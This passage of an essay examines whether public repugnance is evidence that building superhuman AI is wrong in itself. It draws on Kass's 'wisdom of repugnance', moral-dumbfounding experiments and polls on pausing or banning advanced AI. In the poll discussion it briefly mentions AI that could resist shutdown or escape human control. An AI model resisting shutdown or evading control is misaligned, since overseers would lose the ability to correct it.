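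Many people in history have been like the guard. Philosophy Talk's *Repugnant Markets* argues that humans are bad at detecting affronts to dignity in both directions. People once found life insurance repugnant, which now seems silly, and they tolerated slave markets for centuries because it was convenient to ignore what happened there.

But Kass's answer works only where he can say what people have stopped noticing. Anyone living under slavery could have pointed to the slaves, and people can point to the children born through IVF, more than a million by 2003, and to their parents. Kass would say that people have lost sight of the connection between sex and having children, and that parents who can choose their children will end up accepting only the ones who satisfy their wishes. Someone could at least investigate that claim. If it were true of IVF, we would expect parents who used it to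 accept their children less readily than other parents do, which would surprise most people who know such a family.

Callousness also does not fully explain his own change of mind. He told the board that he had revised his view on one substantive question, how much risk it was acceptable to impose on a child conceived this way. A person whose horror has faded has some reason to trust the change if he can say what he has learned.

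A list of repugnances that faded also has a selection problem, because it contains only practices that went ahead. If repugnance stops a practice, nobody finds out whether it would have done any harm. In July 2003, for example, the US government dropped a plan for a market in which people would bet on events connected with terrorism, after senators denounced it as a trade in death. The market might have helped predict an attack, or terrorists might have made money from it. Because it never opened, the case can't be counted as either a false alarm or a disaster avoided.

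Studying only the practices that survived can make repugnance look much less reliable than it is. Suppose 100 new practices repel people, and 50 are wrong and 50 are harmless. People abandon 40 of the wrong ones but only 10 of the harmless ones, perhaps because a harmless practice more often has benefits that somebody will fight for. Of the 50 that remain, 40 are harmless. A historian who studied only those 50 would conclude that repugnance is mistaken 80% of the time, when it was mistaken about half of the original 100.

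The distortion could run the other way. Wrong practices sometimes survive because they make money, as slavery did, and if that happened often enough, the surviving practices would make repugnance seem more reliable than it is. Nobody knows which effect is larger. People also tend to overlook the cases where repugnance was right, because they rarely think of a lasting repugnance as repugnance. They just think that cannibalism is wrong, and don't think to count their repugnance at it as a success.

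Comparing countries can sometimes supply the missing information. The United States and Western European countries forbid people to sell their kidneys, partly from fear that the poor would feel forced to sell. Iran allows payments to living donors, and Roth cites two authors who believe that this has reduced the pressure on patients' relatives to donate a kidney without payment. One such report doesn't settle whether kidney sales are right, but a worldwide ban would have prevented anyone from getting this sort of information. Such a comparison may be impossible for superhuman AI, because a machine built in one country could affect people in all the others.

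### Whether people are getting used to AI

The familiarity reply can also be tested on AI itself, though only on the AI that people have encountered so far. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a summer 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of Americans' unease about AI, that unease should have fallen over the same period.

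Unease about AI did fall for a while. In a yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought that AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. But Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the figure then rose to 39%, one point below its 2023 level. Over the previous two years, the share who considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI had grown from 64% to 70%.

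Young adults turned against AI earlier and more sharply. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Gallup notes that other research has found Generation Z becoming more negative about AI even as they adopt it. The reply would lead us to expect the opposite, since these people can hardly remember being adults without AI.

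Quinnipiac University (2026) found a similar change in less than a year. The share of American adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The figure for education rose from 54% to 64%. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. The share with no opinion about AI's effect on their daily lives fell by seven points, and the share who expected more good than harm fell by four, so many people who made up their minds during that time seem to have decided that AI would do more harm than good.

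Changes over time could have many causes, so it also helps to compare people who use AI a lot with people who don't. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of those who used AI every day said they were worried about it, compared with half of all adults. Daily users made up 27% of the sample, so about 51% of everyone else was worried. That three-point gap is tiny, and familiarity may not explain even that. People who aren't worried about AI are presumably more willing to use it, so we would expect daily users to be somewhat less worried even if using AI had no effect on anyone's feelings.

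Some of these people may have had little choice about using AI, since 31% of employed adults said that their job required it. Daily use also doesn't seem to teach people much about AI. Daily users correctly judged 49% of a set of statements about it, compared with 48% for the public as a whole, though 82% of daily users said that they understood the basics. Familiarity alone apparently doesn't calm people, and daily users are a fairly good test of this because they are familiar with AI without being better informed about it.

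Worry about harm explains the trend better. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Among 18- to 29-year-olds it rose from 62% to 75%, so the group whose opinion of AI fell most also became much more worried about work. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share of adults expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Growing anger also supports this explanation, because people don't usually get angry at something just for being strange. The share of Americans who told the Rutgers researchers they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in 2026.

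Most of the harm people describe has not happened to them, so they have not simply learned from experience that AI is harmful. The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who said AI affected their daily lives at least somewhat stayed at about half in both years. Only 30% of employed people in 2026 were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21%. Most people are therefore worried about other people's jobs or about the future, and much of that worry must have come from the news, their friends and their employers. A young woman who has applied for forty jobs and heard that companies are hiring fewer beginners has some evidence of harm, but she may not know whether AI is to blame.

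Politics has also influenced these feelings. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers that they were confident in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, the figure had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. Both had lived with the same technology over that time, so neither familiarity nor harm can easily explain why they moved in opposite directions. Most likely, they were responding partly to who was in power and who seemed close to the AI companies. To that extent, their feelings are poor evidence about AI of any kind. But majorities of both parties, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans, still wanted strict regulation.

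Someone who still believes that people will get used to AI can reasonably make two arguments. The first is that a few years is not long. Life insurance took decades to become respectable, and a bad year in the polls might look like a small dip by 2050. The second is that AI keeps changing, so people may have to get used to something new every year. An IVF clinic in 1985 was doing roughly what Louise Brown's doctors had done, which gave people time to get used to it, whereas someone who had grown comfortable with a chatbot in 2024 was dealing with something much more capable two years later. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026 Americans became less likely to say that AI was worse than people at driving, medical advice and financial advice.

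This defense could be correct, but it makes the reply much harder to test, since any rise in unease could be attributed to the latest model. It also gives up the original prediction that exposure would calm people fairly soon. And if people find AI more alarming as it becomes more capable, they may be reacting to its capability, which a superhuman AI would have to a far greater degree.

If people's unease has risen because they expect to lose their jobs or think that AI is ruining their children's schools, it is not mere attachment to the familiar, and a government would be foolish to wait for it to pass. But those are objections to what AI does, not to creating a superhuman mind as such, so they don't support Kass's kind of argument from repugnance.

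## The view that repugnance is a reason to reflect

Some repugnance comes from prejudice and some fades as people get used to things, but neither fact discredits all repugnance. Several philosophers have therefore taken a position between Kass and his critics. They treat repugnance as defeasible evidence, but they think one must examine it before knowing how much it should count.

### What reflection adds to a feeling

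Kass never explains what he means by wisdom, which McConnell and Kennett find strange in an essay called "The Wisdom of Repugnance". They grant that a feeling can be right when a person's reasoning is wrong. In an example they take from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, Emily has always believed that she should get a doctorate in chemistry, but her studies make her restless and sad. She thinks these feelings are groundless, yet they drive her to quit, and she feels both lazy and relieved. She understands only later that the program never suited her.

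McConnell and Kennett then change the ending. Emily discovers years later that she was restless because she had absorbed stereotypes about women, and she regrets leaving. On the day she quit, she would have felt the same in both versions, so she couldn't have told from the feeling which one was true. This is a problem for Kass, whose view requires repugnance at a real violation to feel different from repugnance at something merely strange.

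McConnell and Kennett think a wise person's feelings are reliable because she has trained them. A shark's instincts usually lead it to food, but it keeps taking baited hooks because it can't consider whether its instincts suit the situation. A trainee surgeon can notice her disgust at cutting into a body, decide that it is no reason to stop, and eventually no longer feel it. Kass himself has written that surgeons rightly overcome repugnance at mutilation to save the body from something worse. So he needs to explain why reason may overrule repugnance in surgery but not in cloning.

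On this view, a feeling that nobody can articulate is not yet wisdom, though it may become part of it. McConnell and Kennett rely on studies of what ordinary people mean by wisdom, which show that people expect the wise to reflect, admit mistakes and learn from others. Kass can hardly appeal to widely shared repugnance while ignoring this widely shared idea of wisdom. McConnell and Kennett conclude that repugnance at a new technology may be a reason for caution but lacks the authority "to end the conversation".

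*Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that in January 2016 a Scottish committee took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults, on the grounds that there was "no public interest" in pursuing it. The committee may well have been right, but the reason it gave did not explain why the law should stay as it was.

McConnell and Kennett also say that our intuitions about a technology are untrained when the technology is new. This must apply to calm as well as to repugnance, so comfort with the idea of a superhuman mind is also an untrained response.

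In *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance*, Roache and Clarke take a similar position on human enhancement, the use of medicine and technology to raise people's abilities above the normal level. They argue that there is "wisdom in reflecting on repugnance". They think the enhancement debate is stuck because some people feel that human nature is sacred and others don't, and insisting on the feeling won't make others share it. They reject Kass's trust in repugnance, but they also reject the philosopher Peter Singer's advice to disregard moral intuitions, because people could hardly form any moral beliefs without them.

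They also list signs that an intuition may be misleading. It may be hard to put into words, conflict with the person's other beliefs, or concern something far from everyday life. Sometimes they can name a likely bias. People tend to judge an outcome more probable when an example comes easily to mind. In 2007 a Google search for "Brave New World" returned about 21 million hits, while few people knew of the happier future that supporters of enhancement had described.

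Their invitation to reflect is less even-handed than it sounds, because they mostly ask opponents of enhancement to supply arguments. They warn that opponents who refuse will lose by default, since liberal societies usually forbid only what harms other people. This is probably good political advice, but it doesn't show that supporters of enhancement have reflected enough. An engineer who looks forward to superhuman AI could also ask himself whether he has good reasons for his calm or is calm only because his salary depends on it.

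Bryan Caplan, who like Kass starts from simple concrete cases, criticizes him more harshly. Writing for Econlib, he calls repugnance "habitually unreliable" and thinks people should calm down before they judge. He lists things that have repelled people, including vaccination, dissection, Indian food and male nurses. He still feels faint at the sight of a syringe, but when he thinks he needs a shot, he tries to calm down and do what he thinks is right.

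Caplan discounts repugnance when its object is unfamiliar, when it involves bodily fluids or the inside of the body, when other people encourage it, and when we easily get used to it. He says that cloning meets all four conditions, though for the last he is predicting how people would treat clones. Superhuman AI is unfamiliar, and many people encourage unease about it. But it involves no bodily fluids, and Americans have not become calmer about existing AI as more of them have used it. Caplan's tests therefore give less reason to discount this unease than to discount horror at cloning.

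In *What Puts the 'Yuck' in the Yuck Factor?* (2011), the Finnish bioethicist Jussi Niemelä asks what causes the public's strong emotional response to biotechnology. According to Cook, in *Yelping at the yuck factor*, Niemelä thinks that people make sense of living things with a "folk biology", a set of intuitive expectations that cloning violates. Patheos' *Why cloning is yucky* (2010) explains that people intuitively class clones as artifacts because somebody manufactures them. Niemelä concludes that the reaction shows only that cloning is hard to grasp intuitively, which doesn't make it bad or dangerous.

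Yuval Levin, a conservative writer on bioethics, describes almost the same reaction in his New Atlantis article *The Paradox of Conservative Bioethics*. He says that taboos concern "a mixing together of things that ought to be kept separate" and guard the borders between humans, beasts and gods. Even if Niemelä and Levin are both right about the psychology, we still have to ask whether a particular border is worth guarding. A thinking machine crosses the line between things people make and beings that think, so either account might extend to it. But Niemelä's account needs something more to explain moral condemnation, because people don't condemn the Venus flytrap, a plant that eats animals, even though it also violates folk biology.

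### Moral dumbfounding

If repugnance is a reason to reflect, it matters what people find when they reflect. In a study from 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues gave 31 students at the University of Virginia a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on vacation in France. They decide to have sex once, to see what it is like. Julie is taking birth control pills, and Mark also uses a condom. They both enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer.

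An interviewer asked the students whether this was OK and then argued against their reasons for condemning it. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20% of the students said it was OK at first and 32% by the end. Many of the others mentioned inbreeding and then remembered the contraception, or predicted emotional harm although there was none in the story. Eventually many said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He took it as evidence that people usually make moral judgments from an immediate feeling and look for reasons afterwards.

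Royzman and colleagues think most people who condemn Julie and Mark do have reasons. If so, it is a mistake to see these students as holding on to a truth they could not put into words, as Kass's defenders could, or as having nothing to say, as a skeptic could. The researchers asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences (20).

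In a second study, 21 of 28 students condemned the siblings. The interviewer told nearly all of these students that it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". Most then dropped reasons they had given earlier, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 still expected bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

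Royzman and colleagues then looked for students who truly had no reason for condemning the act. Of 53 students, 14 believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had still condemned the act. In interviews, one of them withdrew her verdict, another gave up the principle, and a third explained that he had only meant that society disapproves, which left one student dumbfounded.

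McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, reply that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire is different from basing a judgement on it. Of the 110 people they surveyed, 22 said there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, but 12 of those 22 agreed with a statement that Royzman and colleagues had treated as a reason for condemning it. So McHugh and colleagues excluded only people who agreed with such a reason and had also given it in their own words. Of the 52 who remained, eight were dumbfounded, saying that the act was wrong but that they could not think of a reason. Excluding everyone who agreed with such a reason would have left only 14 people, none of them dumbfounded.

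In a second survey, McHugh and colleagues checked whether people who cited possible harm also objected to boxing and contact sports. Few applied the principle consistently. This is weaker evidence that the reason was an excuse, because a person can think a boxer's career justifies a risk that a night in a beach cabin does not.

Moral dumbfounding is probably real but fairly uncommon. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) found rates of 16% and 20% in computer tasks, or 24% and 32% when bare assertions that the act was wrong were also counted. It may be rarer still for subjects other than sex and the body. *Moral judgment as information processing* points out that most of the test stories involve disgust, which people find harder to justify than anger.

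We therefore shouldn't assume that people who are uneasy about superhuman AI have no reasons. The students' disbelief also matters for anyone who asks about a perfectly safe superhuman AI, because people may answer the question politely while still believing that no such machine would be safe.

### Screening public attitudes

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, turn reflection into a procedure that policymakers could use. Their main example is an online survey that collected some 40 million answers about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. People preferred to save more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and women over men. Savulescu and colleagues don't think policymakers should simply obey such preferences, because many people would probably also favor their own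 ethnic group. But they don't think policymakers should ignore them either, because ethical theories themselves depend on intuitions, and without the public's we would be relying on those of a few philosophers.

Their procedure has two stages. Researchers first discard answers that depend on wording, the order of the questions or a passing mood. They make sure respondents understand the subject, have time to think, and represent the whole population. Where possible, they also compare people's answers with their behavior. In surveys, for example, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so.

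In the second stage, a group of informed, open-minded people compares the remaining attitudes with the main ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which favors whatever produces the most well-being, supports the preference for saving more lives. So does contractualism, which favors rules we would choose without knowing who we were going to be. None of the main theories supports the preference for saving women over men, so the group would reject it however popular it was. A national research program in Singapore, which Savulescu co-leads, is named after this method and includes AI among its subjects, according to a job notice posted by Bauer (2026).

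### "No one should build a mind that surpasses us, even safely"

Suppose a woman called Ruth hears this statement and agrees immediately and with some passion. The procedure can help us decide how much her agreement should count as evidence that creating superhuman minds is wrong in itself.

Ruth first needs full information. She should know that the mind would be better than people at nearly every intellectual task, and that "safely" means it would stay under human control and no tyrant would use it. She should hear about both the diseases it might cure and the surgeons whose patients would no longer want them. Then someone should ask her, as Royzman and colleagues asked their students, whether she can believe the part about safety. If she can't, her answer is about danger, even though the question stipulated safety, and we should set it aside. We should also set it aside if she believes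 that part and her objection disappears. If she believes it and still objects, her feeling deserves more weight than it did at the start.

The wording also needs checking, because "a mind that surpasses us" makes the project sound like a defeat. On another day, an interviewer could ask Ruth whether engineers may develop a securely controlled system that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. If she says yes and can't explain why her answers differ, the phrasing probably produced at least one of them, and neither should count for much. But she might say that she doesn't mind a system, whereas a mind is *someone*, and people have no business manufacturing someone to work for them. In that case she has been consistent, and has discovered what she objects to by hearing the new wording. So whoever runs this test has to decide which differences in wording are irrelevant, which is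 partly a moral judgment.

Someone should also ask Ruth again after a month, without reminding her of her first answer. Royzman and colleagues left four weeks between two of their surveys, partly so that people would be less likely to defend their earlier answers. If Ruth no longer objects and has learned nothing new, her objection probably came from surprise or from something she had just seen in the news, and we should give it much less weight. If she still objects, we can mostly rule out those causes. Waiting twenty years would be a worse test, because by then she might have become used to something wrong.

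How to remove a bias depends on which bias we suspect. If Ruth pictures a murderous robot from a film, we could give her an equally vivid story in which a superhuman mind lives peacefully among people. If her friends all talk about AI with horror, she could answer in private. If we suspect that she dislikes things that cross the line between objects and living beings, we could ask her about a toy dog that answers to its name. If she condemns the toy as strongly as the superhuman mind, her feeling is weak evidence about either. An objection that disappears along with the bias was never much evidence, but if it remains, we have ruled out only the bias we tested. We also can't fully rule out the influence of films, because nobody can undo a lifetime of watching them.

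The same checks on a representative sample would show whether widespread unease lasts, and the likelihood formula illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose again that widespread unease has a probability of 0.8 if creating superhuman minds is wrong in itself and 0.6 if it isn't. Suppose also that the unease has a 3 in 4 chance of passing the checks if creating them is wrong in itself, and a 1 in 3 chance if it isn't. The probabilities of widespread unease that passes the checks are then 0.6 and 0.2. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that creating these minds is wrong in itself would move to 57% on learning of the unease, and to 75% on learning that it had passed.

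If the unease failed the screening, the two probabilities would be 0.2 and 0.4, and her belief would fall to about 33%. That is below the 50% she started with, because she has also learned that people become calm once they are informed and have had time to think. These figures are invented, but whenever well-founded unease is more likely to last than unfounded unease, passing should raise her confidence above 57% and failing should lower it below that.

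An objection that passes every check must still be tested against the ethical theories. A utilitarian would reject the statement if the mind were safe and did more good than harm. A contractualist who didn't know whether she would be a surgeon or a child with leukemia would probably want someone to build the mind, perhaps with some help for the surgeon. A Kantian, who thinks others must respect every person's dignity, would say that people keep that dignity even if something is cleverer than they are, but he would object to creating a rational being merely to use it. The theories therefore give little support to the original statement and more to a narrower one, that no one should build a mind in order to own it.

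Ruth may decide that she meant the narrower statement all along. A yes-or-no vote would have missed this. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu make a similar criticism of referendums in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, saying that the results are often too coarse to capture the reasoning behind people's preferences.

### Explaining horror away, or making excuses for it

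Kass could object that the choice of theories determined the result in advance, much as he objects to the usual ways of discussing reproduction. People who apply theories about well-being, fair rules and respect will find wrongs of those kinds. If creating a superior mind is wrong in some other way, they may miss it even if they apply all three.

This objection is stronger against Savulescu and colleagues than against reflection in general. They adapted their procedure from the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises her judgments to fit her principles and also revises her principles to fit her firmest judgments. They leave out revising the principles, because they want a policy and don't expect to settle which theory is true. Someone using Rawls's original method could keep her judgment, conclude that the theories were incomplete, and add a principle.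 She would then have to work out what else that principle forbade, and might find that it ruled out things she valued.

Levin worries that public argument itself destroys taboos. In a passage that Roache and Clarke quote, he says that once people start listing the pros and cons, the taboo becomes one option among others and slowly ceases to exist. He is right about some taboos. A family that seriously debated whether to eat their grandmother would already have lost something, even if everyone decided against it. But people are already arguing about superhuman AI, so there is no unquestioned taboo to protect. Levin himself concludes that conservatives who want to influence policy in a democracy have to join the argument.

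A skeptic has the opposite complaint, that reflection only supplies excuses for what people already feel. Some evidence supports this. In Royzman and colleagues' interviews, eight of the 21 students who condemned Julie and Mark cited the dangers of inbreeding, despite the two forms of contraception. None of those who heard the counterargument changed their verdict. In McHugh and colleagues' survey of 110 people, only eight changed theirs after reading counterarguments. If Ruth says she has thought hard for a month and still objects, she may have spent the month finding reasons to defend her first reaction.

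Her assurance that she has reflected should therefore count for little. But most of the screening doesn't depend on how well she argues. She can't easily argue away the effect of a change in wording if she doesn't know that anyone is comparing her answers. Once she gives a reason, other people can check it, as anyone can check the worry about inbreeding against the story. People sometimes back down, as two of Royzman and colleagues' students did when the interviewer pointed out that their answers conflicted.

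The skeptic's case is strongest when a person's reasons keep changing while the verdict stays the same. If Ruth objected because of jobs, then safety, then human dignity, switching reasons each time someone answered her, the feeling probably came first and none of those reasons explains it. The feeling might still be right, but her arguments would have added no support for it.

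## What polls say about superhuman AI

Screening Ruth's objection properly would take several conversations spread over a month. A pollster has perhaps a minute for each question and offers a short list of answers. American pollsters have nevertheless asked many people whether to pause, stop or ban the most advanced AI, and the share who say yes ranges from 21% to 68% across polls. Much of that range comes from differences in the other answers offered, so Americans' views probably don't vary that much.

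### Never, or not until it is safe

According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of American adults think superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% want it developed as quickly as possible. The institute is a think tank that works to steer technology away from "extreme large-scale risks". Its figures come from a survey of 2,000 people between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

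The 64% combines two different opinions. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the public affairs firm that ran the survey, shows that 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, which leaves about 34% who would allow it once someone had shown that it was safe. The 5% includes only those who favored development at top speed. In all, 16% were content for companies to go ahead, most of them through normal business processes, and the firm classed another 16% as ambiguous.

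The split matters for an argument like Kass's because people who would allow superhuman AI once it was safe do not seem to think that creating it is wrong in itself. The people in this survey who do think so are probably all among the 30% who answered "never". But some of the 30% may object only to the danger, since anyone who believes that nobody could ever control such a machine has a good reason to give that answer. They resemble the students who condemned Julie and Mark because they did not believe the story's claim that nobody got hurt.

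Even the whole 30% is far smaller than the 88% of Americans who called human cloning morally wrong in 2001. The comparison is a little unfair, because Gallup asked only whether cloning was morally acceptable or morally wrong, and some of the 88% might have chosen "not until it is safe" if Gallup had offered it. But if unease about superhuman AI were as firm as the repugnance at cloning, we would expect more than 30% of people to rule it out for good.

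The survey also asked about "expert-level" AI, which would perform as well as skilled humans but not surpass the best of them. Only 17% said that nobody should ever develop it, and 40% wanted to wait until it was safe. For superhuman AI, the share who answered "never" was 13 points higher, and the share who wanted to wait was about six points lower. Of these polls, this one comes closest to isolating unease about superiority itself, but it doesn't fully do so, because a machine that surpasses people would also be harder to control. Only the description of superhuman AI mentioned systems that could "outmaneuver human organizations" and improve themselves.

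Bryson Gillette ran another poll in late September 2026, this time of 1,000 registered voters and with a shorter definition of superintelligent AI as AI that outdoes people at almost everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Some of that opposition may be to companies building it rather than to the technology itself, just as someone could object to a social media company running a nuclear reactor without objecting to nuclear power. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

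The highest figure comes from a poll on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The week after the announcement, the polling firm Data for Progress asked just over 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. According to Common Dreams, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it.

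The rise from 30% to 68% in a year doesn't show that the share of Americans who want a permanent ban more than doubled, because the later question joined the ban to a temporary pause. A voter who wanted only the pause had to accept both or reject both. The bill's ban is also narrower than it sounds. Common Dreams describes it as covering programs that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. A superhuman AI that switched off when its owner told it to might fall outside that definition, so a voter could support the bill without objecting to a safe superhuman mind.

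People agree most readily with limits on superhuman AI when the statement includes a condition for lifting them. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it, and 8% disagreed. In 2023 the institute reported that 63% of voters wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. Preventing superintelligence is a stronger demand than waiting for proof of control, so the difference between 63% and 82% does not show that opposition has grown.

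### Slowing down and stopping

Many pollsters ask about AI in general, or about "powerful" AI, without mentioning machines that surpass people. These polls consistently find that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". The survey was conducted in February with 5,119 adults, a sample size given in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, in which 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

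The two polls differ mainly in how they treated people without an opinion. Pew recorded 16% as not sure, whereas the answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99%, so nearly everybody chose a speed. Some people who were unsure probably chose "about right".

A person can think AI is moving too fast and still want superhuman AI eventually. They may also be thinking of something other than superhuman AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed, worries most about jobs and pictures self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. Those trucks would not need superhuman intelligence, though he later mentions *The Terminator* too.

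When polls offer both slowing AI development and stopping it, more people choose slowing it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll with four options, 47% of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, reports in its headline that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Even Quinnipiac's "stop" option was temporary, so choosing it did not mean opposing such systems permanently.

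Support for stopping AI development is higher when the question doesn't offer slowing down as an alternative. Public First polled 2,064 adults for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September 2026, asking them to choose between pausing AI development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because advanced AI could bring great benefits. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey considered several approaches one at a time, and 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

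The table sets these three results beside two from the AI Policy Institute, which tested the same proposed ban against different alternatives.

| Survey | Proposal | Alternative | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Pause until proven safe | None, since people judged each approach separately | 64% |
| Public First, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | Pause to reduce the risks | Continue for the benefits | 48% |
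| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slow down, or one of two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on AI more powerful than today's until proven safe | No regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

The first three surveys differ in date, wording and the alternatives they offered, so they can't show on their own why support fell. The AI Policy Institute's two results are much better evidence because they come from one survey. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. If everyone answered both questions, at least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but not over mandatory standards.

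These voters were consistent in preferring rules for AI companies to a ban, and a ban to no rules at all. The institute likewise interprets support for a ban more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition. It found the same pattern with local data centers. A ban on them had 57% support when the alternative was a data center with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative came with rules.

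Advocates of a ban could therefore truthfully report that 63% of voters prefer one, and opponents that only 21% do. The lower figure is more relevant to Kass's argument, because someone who thought it wrong in itself to build a certain kind of machine would not be satisfied by a rule that companies must build it carefully, just as an opponent of human cloning would not be satisfied by licensed clinics. But the 21% is a rough guide. The ban covered every system more powerful than today's, so someone who objects only to superhuman minds might reasonably have chosen standards instead, as the better policy for less powerful systems. Others may have chosen the ban purely out of fear, since it would end once research had shown the systems to be safe.

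Polls find much larger majorities for caution than for a pause. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that eight in ten registered voters favored a careful approach to developing AI to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Few chose speed even though the question gave a strong reason for it. But few people oppose being careful, and an engineer at an AI company could favor the careful approach without thinking their own work is wrong.

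### Sponsors, definitions and the habit of agreeing

Most poll questions about machines smarter than people come from organizations with a stake in the answer or from firms that do political work. The Future of Life Institute's report has "Prohibition" in its title and calls the results a "clear mandate" in its conclusion. The AI Policy Institute announced one of its polls, in *New Polling*, with the words "Overwhelming majority". Sponsors like these can choose which questions to ask and which answers to present most prominently.

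Advocacy groups' influence on polling is easier to see in the headlines than in the numbers. The Future of Life Institute featured the 5% who want superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and included only in its full report the 16% who were content for companies to proceed. But pollsters that aren't campaigning also find widespread unease. Pew and AP-NORC both found that more than 60% say AI is moving too fast, and 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop. The AI Policy Institute also published a result in which a ban lost by 66% to 21%. That result would hurt a campaign for a ban, but it suits a campaign for mandatory standards, and the institute's report is largely about how popular those standards are.

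The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly calling for a slowdown in the autumn of 2026, which could have inflated the results of polls taken then. But those calls can't explain all of the unease. The Future of Life Institute ran its survey a year earlier, and Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists a 2023 poll in which 72% of voters already preferred slowing AI down.

Many people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, especially if they have not thought about it before. The AI Policy Institute's three statements about control were all in favor of it. Besides the one about smarter-than-human AI, 86% of voters agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control. Someone who agreed with everything out of politeness would have counted as a supporter of control three times. A pollster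 can measure this habit by giving half the sample the opposite statement, for example that companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans before they have shown that they can control it.

The Future of Life Institute's survey shows a sign of the same habit. While 64% supported an immediate pause, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37% supported both. A person could consistently want a pause now and slow progress later. Among people who work in AI, however, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported two incompatible approaches.

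The habit of agreeing with survey statements can't account for most of the unease, though. When voters polled by the AI Policy Institute had to choose between two policies, there was no single statement to agree with, and they still preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The institute also worded its question about federal oversight eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. I would not read much into whether the true figure for a particular safeguard is 70% or 85%, but the majority support for oversight doesn't depend on any one wording.

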